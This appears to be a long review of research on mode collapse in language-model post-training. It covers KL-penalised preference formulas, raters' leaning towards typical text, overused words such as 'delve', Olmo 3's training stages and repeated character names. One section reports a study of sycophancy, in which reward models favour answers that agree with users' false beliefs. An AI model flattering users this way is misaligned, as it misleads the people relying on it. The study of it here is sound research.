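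The researchers also collected 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and compared three measures of variety with three of quality. Their method offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations, and it beat all the more refined ways of sampling from the DPO model on six. With 128 attempts at each problem, it solved 10% more hard school-level maths problems than standard DPO. Standard DPO did better on easy and medium problems, which makes sense if the most favoured approach is usually right. The method also made the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions a better guide to whether it was correct.

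Giving entropy more weight increased variety, as the theory predicts. But quality fell as α rose, so the method worked best somewhere between standard training and α = 1, the setting that would match the raters' proportions. The experiments didn't test whether standard training reaches the extreme probabilities in the formula.

Xiao and colleagues show why a developer can't just reward entropy and drop the starting model. When they did this with OPT-1.3B, a small language model, its output stopped resembling human writing. Most strings of tokens are nonsense, so rewarding a model for spreading its output over all of them favours nonsense. They had to restrict the method to answers that resembled natural language. This version came closer to the reward model's preferences than standard RLHF did, by 29% on one model and 41% on another.

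### Equal rewards and the pull of expected return

GX-Chen and colleagues analyse the same formula without assuming that the rewards come from raters. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the better answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential term is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. If a checker gives a rare correct solution and a common one the same reward, the rare one therefore remains less likely by the same factor.

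They tested this by training a language model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with a standard penalty ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. Under the formula, equal rewards should preserve the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it doesn't predict this result unless that model almost never wrote 2. Something in the training process must have narrowed the answers further.

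Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose an explanation. They study a simplified model that picks one of several outcomes and makes small, continuous adjustments to raise its average reward, or expected return. An outcome's advantage, a, is its reward minus the current average. If p_A and p_B are the current probabilities of A and B, then

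rate of change of log(p_A / p_B) = p_A · a_A − p_B · a_B

Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability, so an outcome the model already produces more often gets a larger push. Suppose the model gives correct answer A 50% of the time, correct answer B 30%, and a wrong answer 20%. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The push is 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B. A's lead over B grows, although the two are equally good, and its next push is larger relative to B's.

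Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, even when the rewards are equal, but their equation supports a weaker claim. If every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and nothing changes. In the example, the pushes shrink as the wrong answers disappear, so the drift towards A slows but never stops. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio back towards its starting value. The researchers acknowledge that this opposes the collapse, but say that developers must tune the penalty carefully. Their argument applies most directly to training without a penalty, which is common when a program checks the answers.

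Their remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's current frequency, which cancels the advantage of being common. They tried it on a grid with four equally good regions, where a standard algorithm settled on one even with an added incentive for entropy. The corrected version found all four. In a larger, four-dimensional grid, the correction reduced the error by only about 30%. Applying it to open-ended writing would also require a way to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same outcome.

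GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the rewards of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, by just enough to make all good answers equally likely in the target. In the number task, many of the corrected runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. They then trained a small chat model on real users' requests. Standard training lowered the model's variety of meaning from 0.220 to about 0.19 on their measure, but increased its variety of wording. The average number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.0 to about 3.9. The correction raised that number to between 4.1 and 4.6, but did not improve variety of meaning. These losses from standard training are far smaller than the formula's extreme cases suggest, perhaps because a real run may stop well before it reaches its target and many answers may have similar rewards.

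### Possible but improbable answers

Some researchers think the KL penalty guards against collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) make this argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, for a system in which one model writes faulty reasoning steps and another tries to catch them. An exponential is always greater than zero, so every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability in the ideal tuned model. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on image generation, also credits the penalty with limiting collapse, with β set to 0.01 and 0.02.

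The penalty preserves more variety than training on reward alone, which would remove every answer but the best. But it can still leave some answers too rare for anyone to see. When raters split 80 to 20 and β is 0.1, the minority's answer appears about once in a million tries. *SAGE* (2026) also notes that training multiplies the starting probabilities, so unusual solutions can stay rare even when a checker accepts them.

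The safeguard also assumes that the model can reach the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when it can't, a small β will favour narrow models. Suppose the ideal model, which is both varied and always correct, is out of reach, and training can produce only two others. One gives varied answers, of which 95% are correct, and has a KL divergence of 0.5 from the starting model. The other repeats a few safe answers, is correct 99% of the time, and has a divergence of 3. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the narrow model scores higher whenever β is below 0.016. The paper's prediction is qualitative, so it doesn't tell us how often such a choice arises in real training.

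Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) see more promise in changing the form of the penalty. The standard KL divergence averages over the tuned model's answers, so it only slightly penalises dropping an answer that the starting model gave. Swapping the two models in the formula puts a large penalty on dropped answers. GX-Chen and colleagues derived the optimum for this reversed penalty, which isn't exponential in the reward. In the 60 to 40 example, it would give A 89% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, B would still appear about once in 80 answers, whereas under the standard penalty it would almost never appear.

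The form of the penalty therefore strongly affects whether a minority answer survives, but A dominates under both forms. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the strength of the penalty and the rewards themselves more important than its form. They found that neither form prevented collapse in the number task without their correction.

### The highest score need not go to the familiar answer

The formula concentrates outputs on whichever answer raters prefer, whether or not it is conventional. If 60% of raters preferred an odd joke to the scarecrow joke, and the starting model was equally likely to produce either, a model tuned at β = 0.1 would produce the odd one 98% of the time.

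The starting model already favours common phrases. When rewards are equal, the ideal tuned model favours them to the same degree. It becomes more conventional than the starting model only if conventional answers earn higher rewards, and experiments are needed to show whether raters prefer such answers.

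## Whether raters favour familiar answers

Raters can prefer a familiar answer simply because it is better. The usual explanation of a tax rule may have become common because it is clear, and the common answer to a factual question is often right. To measure how much raters favour familiarity itself, researchers therefore have to compare answers that are equally good.

### A measured leaning towards typical text

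Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tried to do this with HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness score. They measured each answer's typicality as its average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

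If raters cared only about merit, typicality wouldn't help to predict which of two equally good answers they preferred. Zhang and colleagues tested this by splitting the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

Here r_true is the merit of answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the answer's probability under the base model, and α is the weight raters give to typicality, so a positive α means they favour conventional text. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the pairs gave an α of 0.57 with Llama as the base model and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07.

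Both estimates are at least eight standard errors above zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the preference is moderate. Raters chose the more typical answer about 59% of the time when it was more typical by one standard deviation of the gaps in these pairs. The estimates fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49, when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

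Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs of answers from each of four other datasets and counted how often the preferred answer was the more typical one. Across five smaller base models, the figure ranged from 52% to 62%. This evidence is weaker because the answers in each pair weren't matched for correctness. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the answers in one dataset, and another mixed human and machine labels. The lowest figures, 52% to 56%, came from people's judgments of summaries, and 52% is within sampling error of an even split.

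The answers in each matched pair are equally correct, but one may still be clearer, more complete or better written. A garbled sentence is improbable under a base model and unhelpful to a reader, so part of α may be a reward for competent prose. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological findings that make a preference for familiar text plausible. People come to like things they have encountered before, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. But the HelpSteer ratings don't record what the raters found familiar.

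If raters do favour familiar answers, collecting more ratings won't remove that preference. A larger sample reduces random error, but not a preference that most raters share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point, but also notes that a model's answers can be more varied than the ones it is meant to match, depending on the model and the data.

### From a leaning to an exponent

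Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal tuned model shows what training would do with the leaning. The typicality term becomes exp(α · log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. It combines with the π_ref already in the formula to give

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 6. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the starting model tells the first twice as often as the second. The tuned model's odds are 2 to the sixth power, so it tells the first joke 64 times as often. With α at zero, the odds would have stayed at 2 to 1.

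A better joke can still overcome raters' preference for typical ones. If 60% of raters would prefer the second joke on merit alone, the tuned model tells the two about equally often. If raters had no preference for typical jokes, it would tell the second 29 times as often as the first.

When many answers are equally good, the exponent pushes the model towards those the starting model already gave most often, so its answers become more alike. Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tie-breaker in such cases. The ICML version of *Verbalized Sampling* calls raters' preference for typical answers a "fundamental, pervasive" cause of mode collapse.

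However, the measured α can't be used in this formula unchanged. The researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of L tokens, the whole-answer value is L times the average, so the exponent should be 1 + α/(βL). For two answers of 100 tokens each, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.05, and odds of 2 to 1 become 2.07 to 1. The figure of 64 to 1 would apply only to answers of a single token, such as a choice between two short names.

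Raters' preference for typical text could still have a large effect on long answers. If two 100-token answers are one standard deviation apart in typicality, raters favour the more typical one by odds of about 1.4 to 1. Training at β = 0.1 would then multiply the odds of the model giving that answer rather than the other by about 33. But raters would barely distinguish two 100-token answers whose total probabilities differ by a factor of two, because the answers are almost equally typical per token. The HelpSteer estimate therefore supports a strong push away from noticeably unusual text, but not towards the single most probable answer.

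### The puzzle of "delve"

Another way to test the raters is to use words that ChatGPT overuses. In abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 times per million in 2024. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 such words. Each had become much more common without an obvious cause, and ChatGPT-3.5 used each more often in abstracts than scientists did.

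The researchers first looked for the source of ChatGPT's overused words in text the model might have learned from. The words were far rarer in news, Wikipedia and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing. A collection of regional varieties of English also didn't support the popular theory that raters had passed on the vocabulary of Nigerian English. The researchers then compared two versions of Llama 2. ChatGPT's abstracts were about as predictable as human ones to the base model, but clearly more predictable than human ones to the chat model. That suggests tuning played a part, but the chat model had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

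Juzek and Ward then recruited 201 people in India to act as raters. ChatGPT-3.5 had written two versions of each abstract, one with at least three of the overused words and one with none. Each participant chose between the two versions of five abstracts. These pairs were mixed with ten others in which neither version had the words, and with several checks on attention and English. After exclusions, 607 relevant choices remained.

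Participants chose the versions without the overused words slightly more often, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.174). In half of the test pairs, the version with those words had "delve" in its first sentence, and participants rejected that version about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. The researchers call the experiment inconclusive and blame part of its design. Requiring an abstract to include "surpasses" will probably make it worse if the study doesn't report beating anything.

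In their second experiment, Juzek and Ward avoided forcing words into the text. For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they had the base and tuned versions of the small model Llama 3.2-3B continue almost 10,000 abstracts, and listed the words that the tuned version used more. The frequency of "nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51 per million. The tuned model then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. The researchers discarded any that contained "delve" or the other notorious words, then paired versions of similar length, one with many of the listed words and one with few.

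This time they recruited 400 people, nine-tenths in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers AI companies often hire. Almost half failed the checks for attention and speed. In the remaining 4,039 choices, participants chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time. When that version included "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because that word had also begun to stand out.

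Training could amplify even this small preference. At β = 0.1, a 52.4% preference becomes 72% if the starting model gives both versions equally often. But the evidence for the preference is weaker than the paper suggests. Its main test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero instead of from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error that puts 52.4% only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. If raters had no preference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than one time in ten.

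Together, the two experiments modestly support the idea that raters helped spread these words, but they give less support to the idea that raters prefer the familiar. The base model hardly ever wrote "nuanced", so an abstract with that word is probably less typical by Zhang and colleagues' measure. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality. They also note that most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots and that raters tend to be young, so the preference may reflect ordinary generational change in the language. Under either explanation, training could make a model's vocabulary more uniform while moving it away from what people usually write.

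### When a leaning grows in training

Training doesn't always amplify a trait that raters prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when it does. The paper is about models' tendency to agree with users who are wrong, but the mathematics applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks, including conventionality.

Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that have the trait. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among those answers, and m₀ the average among the rest. In the ideal tuned model, the share changes by

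p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all the answers. The trait becomes more common exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the starting model always or never shows the trait, because training then has no alternative to promote.

When β is very large, so that training hardly changes the model, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. Even then, familiar answers can win most comparisons and still become rarer. Suppose half of a model's jokes are old. Nine in ten of the old jokes beat a new joke 60% of the time, and the rest are so worn that they lose 99% of the time. Old jokes win 54% of the comparisons overall, but the worn ones bring their average reward slightly below that of new jokes. Very weak training, with β above about 10, would therefore make old jokes slightly rarer.

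At β = 0.1, the effect reverses. Training nearly eliminates the worn-out joke but makes the other old jokes more common, so the total share of old jokes rises from 50% to 98%. The exponential gives most weight to the highest rewards, so at realistic settings a trait spreads if it is common among the top-scoring answers.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with a user's false beliefs. They wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts.

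Shapira and colleagues next had a fine-tuned model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the others. On most prompts, the shift was towards correcting the user. They tested only agreement, but the same method could compare typical answers with unusual ones, which would show more directly than the HelpSteer regression whether training favours conventional answers.

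### Bold text and varied vocabulary

Public votes show what people choose when they bring their own questions. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes for a clear winner among French-language answers on Compar:IA, the French government's counterpart to the comparison site Arena. They added features of the text to the Bradley–Terry formula, along with a term for each of 116 models, so that a feature wouldn't seem to win votes merely because strong models tend to use it.

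Length, lists, headings and bold text often occur together, so their separate contributions are hard to estimate. Two features, bold text and varied vocabulary, kept a stable link with winning whatever else was in the analysis. One standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into roughly 53 to 47. More varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within each 50-word stretch, went with 16.8% higher odds, or about 54 to 46.

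The link with vocabulary remained when the researchers used a different measure of variety, excluded common function words or excluded capitalised words such as names. It was much weaker for short answers than for long ones. The link with bold text depended more on the setting. More bold text went with 15.8% higher odds of winning in single exchanges, but only 3.1% higher odds after several turns of conversation. People choose whether to continue a conversation, so the difference doesn't show that reading more makes them care less about formatting.

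Voters who simply preferred familiar answers wouldn't obviously reward a wider vocabulary, because answers that avoid repeating words probably use rarer ones, which would make them less typical under a base model. The study didn't measure typicality directly, but the researchers tried a related measure on an earlier version of the data: how predictable each answer was to a French language model. It added nothing once they accounted for length and readability. They didn't repeat the calculation for the larger dataset, but it is the nearest test of Zhang and colleagues' finding on public votes, and it didn't show the same preference for typical answers.

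The votes are consistent with the claim that training makes answers more alike. A model could use a varied vocabulary within each answer and still give every user the same eulogy. If voters favour bold text, training on their votes could also produce answers that all use it. It is harder to say whether voters like bold because it is familiar. Bold is unusual in most prose, but people who use chatbots every day see it constantly.

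The votes also don't show that either feature caused an answer to win. A model may use bold well when it has organised its points well, so voters may be rewarding the organisation. Zilinskas and colleagues say that settling this would take an experiment that randomly varies the formatting and keeps the content the same.

### Trained writers and general readers

Which text readers prefer can depend on who the readers are. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of leading creative-writing programmes and three chat models from 2024 to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them. The trained writers never judged their own work.

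Trained writers preferred the AI passage for writing quality about 27% of the time, while general readers preferred it about 57% of the time. The paper reports these results as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which look more extreme because they divide the AI's odds of being chosen by the human's odds. When asked which passage better matched the author's style, trained writers again strongly favoured the human one, while general readers had no significant preference.

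Clichés explain part of the difference. Trained writers liked a passage less the more strongly AI-detection software flagged it as machine-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship. General readers didn't mark such passages down. Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on one author's complete works at a time, which removed most of the signs that the software had detected. After this, trained writers preferred the AI's writing to the human passages 58% of the time, and general readers preferred it 70% of the time. General readers' preference for AI writing therefore grew once it had lost most of its usual mannerisms, which makes it unlikely that they had chosen it for its clichés.

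In earlier comparisons, ordinary readers tended to prefer AI writing and experts tended not to. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) offers a reason for this disagreement. The researchers combined five datasets containing 1,471 stories and judgments from 101 people. They trained a model for each reader to predict that reader's preferences from 17 features of the text, then grouped readers by the features that mattered most. One group, mainly non-experts, responded to readability and richness of language, while the other, mainly experts, responded to the development of themes, variety of rhetoric and changes in emotion.

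The importance scores show which features help predict a reader's choices, but not whether the reader wants more or less of them. Experts and non-experts also mostly judged different stories, which may explain some of the difference between the groups. Chakrabarty and colleagues' study is stronger on this point because both groups judged passages from the same writing tasks.

Training on one group's choices could produce the opposite model from training on the other's. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write like the prompted chatbots or like the human experts, and β is 0.1. Training on the general readers' choices would make it write like the chatbots 95% of the time, while training on the trained writers' choices would make it do so about once in 27,000 passages. The general readers' choices would have this strong effect even though the readers barely agreed with one another.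 On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers.

The typicality estimate comes from annotators who scored other people's conversations, and Juzek and Ward recruited participants to resemble such annotators. Commercial models learn from neither group. Visitors to comparison sites and people who press rating buttons judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that this makes a reward model more likely to favour agreement with users, because someone whose question rests on a mistaken belief will probably still hold it when rating the answer.

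## Which stage of training narrows a model

In 2022, a user asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 for a random number between 0 and 100 and found that it gave 97 far more often than any other number. OpenAI's older model davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, though it gave 42 slightly more often. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 often replied that the question had no single answer. The user described these cases in a forum post that popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models, and attributed the behaviour to RLHF.

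That explanation turned out to be wrong, because OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. According to documentation the company published in late November 2022, it had fine-tuned the model on examples that people wrote and on model-written answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Human approval had therefore helped shape the model, but apparently without reinforcement learning.

In early 2023, other researchers compared text-davinci-002 with its actual base model, code-davinci-002, and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The RLHF model's answers didn't converge on 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's answers weren't consistently more spread out than the tuned models'. The researchers knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than ordinary fine-tuning, and pointed out that the KL penalty in RLHF should limit it.

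Their test measured how uncertain each model was about its next token, which can miss repetition in longer texts. Researchers at OpenAI once trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended in a wedding party no matter how they began. A model like that could still score as varied on a token-by-token measure if its wording varied before the ending.

Newer chat models also pick some numbers more often than others. In a test from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose 42 in 91% of its answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time. The paper also compares base and tuned models and describes the results as consistent with post-training being the cause.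 But post-training includes both learning from examples and learning from ratings, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

### An early comparison of examples and ratings

In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison between models with only supervised fine-tuning and models trained with RLHF. They tested the models on summarising text and following general instructions. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, RLHF made the summaries less varied on several measures of wording and meaning, both when the model summarised one text repeatedly and when it summarised different texts. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in variety when the models followed instructions.

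The results for summaries are good evidence that a preference stage can narrow a model's answers further after fine-tuning. The result for instructions shows that this doesn't always happen. That result matters more for chatbots, because most of their users bring them many kinds of questions and requests, not only requests for summaries.

Later studies found the steepest loss of diversity at different stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites work that found it at direct preference optimization (DPO) for stories, at the reward stage for other creative tasks, and at supervised fine-tuning for reasoning. Those studies used different models and data, so their results might differ for reasons other than the training methods.

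### Following Olmo 3 through its training

Karouzos and colleagues therefore followed a single family of models, Olmo 3, whose developers had published its intermediate versions. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, from three lines of training that started from the same base model.

Models in the Think line reason at length before answering. Their developers first fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then applied DPO, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.

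The Instruct line, which answers directly, went through the same three stages with different data. Its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from more sources, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Its fine-tuning started from the already fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. The third line, RL-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without fine-tuning or DPO.

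For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 answers and measured how much they differed in meaning, as one minus the average similarity of their embeddings. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring. The 15 tasks ranged from maths and programming to stories and contested questions. The table shows how much variety each stage added or removed on six of these tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

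| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 | −29 |
| School maths | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 | −5 |
| Questions that invite a misconception | −66 | −13 | 0 | −8 | −48 | −12 | −1 |
| General requests | −56 | −7 | +9 | −47 | −15 | −2 | −24 |
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 0 |
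| Contested questions | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 | −5 |
| Average of all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 | −7 |

The Think line lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, on every task. The Instruct line lost an average of 38 points during supervised fine-tuning and 23 during DPO, and it lost more during fine-tuning on nine of the 15 tasks. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader data moved the Instruct line's sharpest drop to DPO, but their averages don't support that. Their results do support the narrower claim that DPO removed more variety from the Instruct line than from the Think line.

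The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had only 38% of the base model's variety. Fine-tuning it again on the Instruct data raised that to 62%. The preference stage, DPO, then brought it down to 39%, cancelling nearly all of the gain.

DPO removed about 37% of the variety that the Instruct model still had, but only about a tenth of what the Think model still had. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the earlier fine-tuning. They argue that if a model already gives nearly the same answer every time, the preferred and rejected answers in a pair will both be close to that answer, so DPO will change the model very little. The two models were also trained on somewhat different preference pairs, and nobody swapped the pairs to test the explanation.

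On the tasks where people would most want variety, the Instruct line seems to have inherited much of its loss of variety from the fine-tuned Think model. That model had already lost 56 points on stories and 75 on contested questions, and training on the Instruct data recovered only 7 and 10 of those points. DPO still reduced the variety that remained. On contested questions, the average distance between answers fell by about a third, from 0.141 to 0.096.

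These preference pairs are also a poor substitute for human approval. Olmo 3's developers built pairs with a method called Delta Learning and, for the Instruct line, added others that a GPT model had judged. The study mentions no human ratings, so it shows how preference tuning can affect variety, but not whether the effect came from people preferring familiar answers.

### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

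RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, even though it had no KL penalty. These runs stopped far short of the collapse that Sinha and colleagues had argued was inevitable when training on expected reward. The type of reward made some difference. The version rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the variety, while a version rewarded for code that passed tests kept 88%.

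But RL-Zero may have kept its variety partly because training changed it so little. Its versions solved between 50% and 61% of the school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the finished Instruct model and 93% for the finished Think model. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini judged its stories against the base model's, they won only about half the time. RL-Zero shows that checked rewards needn't narrow a model much, but not that a developer can combine the Instruct model's quality with the base model's variety.

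Reinforcement learning also affected the two longer lines differently, slightly increasing the Think line's variety on average and reducing the Instruct line's. On school maths, the Instruct model's DPO stage added 21 points of variety, and reinforcement learning then removed 37. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model's answers were already so alike that reinforcement learning could only make them more varied, while the Instruct model still had variety to lose.

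### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, and that loss is welcome. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate it from other losses of variety on six tasks where a program can check the answers. They measured the variety of all 16 answers, then of the correct ones alone. If most of the fall in variety remains among the correct answers, the model is giving fewer kinds of correct answer.

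They calculated that about 83% of the fall remained among correct answers on instruction-following tests, and between 57% and 64% on the maths tasks. On the two programming tasks, the figures were 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval.

The published averages suggest a larger share for MBPP. In the Think line, the distance between programs fell from 0.291 to 0.089 overall, and from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct programs. The second drop is 65% of the first, and the same calculation for the Instruct line gives 62%. The low HumanEval figure is also based on little data, because the base model solved few of those problems and so left few correct programs to compare.

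Losing variety among correct answers can make majority voting less useful. This common way to improve a model's accuracy involves collecting several answers and taking the most frequent one. With 16 answers to each school maths problem, voting raised the base model's score from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 percentage points. The Think model had less to gain because it was already far more accurate, but repeating the same answers also made extra attempts less useful. On questions that invite a misconception, voting generally lowered scores because models tended to agree on the misconception.

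Stories can't be separated into correct and incorrect ones. The base model's 16 stories for each prompt had a Vendi score of 6.9, which means they were about as varied as seven unrelated stories. The finished Think and Instruct models both scored about 2.6, but GPT-4.1 mini picked their stories over the base model's in 97% of comparisons. In the Think line, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the stories became more similar. Someone would probably choose a finished model for one good story but might not for a set of sixteen.

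### How much the training data explains

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety depends on the composition of the training data, not just the training method. They advise developers who value variety not to take all their fine-tuning examples from one or two teacher models. Two teachers with similar habits would give the Think model a narrow range of answers to imitate, and imitating them well would narrow its own answers.

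This is plausible, but the study didn't vary the data alone. The Instruct line used more sources than the Think line, but it also used a different kind of training example and had an extra round of fine-tuning, since it was built on a Think model. Any of these differences could have restored some variety.

The two lines also ended with similar variety, with Think keeping 38% of the base model's variety and Instruct 34%. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that the data seems to affect when and how sharply a model narrows, but not how much variety it has at the end. That weakens their advice, because a developer who uses more teachers may lose the added variety at the preference stage.

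The researchers tested whether the Think models give narrow answers because they reason first. They report that making the models answer without reasoning didn't restore variety. Their figures support this on most tasks, but not on summaries. The distance between the Think model's news summaries rose from 0.091 to 0.220 on one dataset and from 0.092 to 0.167 on another. On the first dataset, the summaries also became much worse, and the share that GPT-4.1 mini preferred to reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%. The extra variety may have come mostly from bad summaries, but the reasoning format clearly mattered more on this task than the researchers suggest.

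### Fine-tuning can add variety as well as remove it

If fine-tuning makes a model imitate its examples, varied examples should produce varied answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* gives this idea a mathematical form. It measures repetition by the chance that two answers drawn independently are the same. If p is the distribution of people's answers to a prompt and q is the model's, then

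|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

where C is that chance. A divergence of 0.01 allows the two chances to differ by at most 0.1. The more closely the model fits people's answers, the more closely its variety must match theirs.

Errors in estimating how often people give each answer can make a model's answers less varied or more varied than people's. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so that two of them agree half the time. If the model estimates the split as 60 to 40, it will repeat itself 52% of the time, whichever answer it overestimates, so it is too uniform. If people split 80 to 20, two of them agree 68% of the time, but a model that estimates 70 to 30 will repeat itself only 58% of the time, so it is too varied.

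The researchers tested this with four small chat models from Google and Alibaba, using people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models repeated their own answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people from the same demographic group agreed with each other. After fine-tuning on more than roughly 3,000 examples, all four were typically within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could increase repetition. One model that started close to the human level rose to 2.2 times that level on an American survey before it fell again.

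The researchers repeated the test with people's solutions to programming problems. Before fine-tuning, two models wrote programs that were less varied than people's, and two wrote programs that were more varied. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

The four models had already been tuned as assistants, so these results show that later training on people's answers can correct a lack of variety, but not which stage caused it. The experiments also didn't include preference tuning, which can train a model toward a much narrower distribution of answers than the raters' own choices, however much data it uses.

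The surveys also collected answers from thousands of people, whereas chatbot developers often take their examples from a few other models. Those examples may already be similar to each other, and a model fine-tuned on them could give answers that vary just as little.

### Elias and the lighthouse

The names in chatbots' stories offer a more specific link to the data. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied stories by 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. Google's Gemma models often use Elara, while Elias is common in stories by several others. Letting models reason before writing didn't change which names they used most.

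According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Sil Hamilton and David Mimno traced one such habit, a recurring story pattern featuring a character named Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. That is a small part of a modern fine-tuning set, which often contains millions of examples. If so few stories are enough to give a model a stock character and setting, the pattern can keep appearing even if raters don't like it.

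Finding the stories doesn't quite prove that they caused the habit. The strongest test would be to retrain the model without them and see whether Elias disappears. A later preference stage could also have made him more common, if raters preferred the lighthouse stories or a reward model scored them higher. But the stories are a plausible source for at least one repeated choice, and they could have produced it without any approval ratings.

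### A study that found no significant effect

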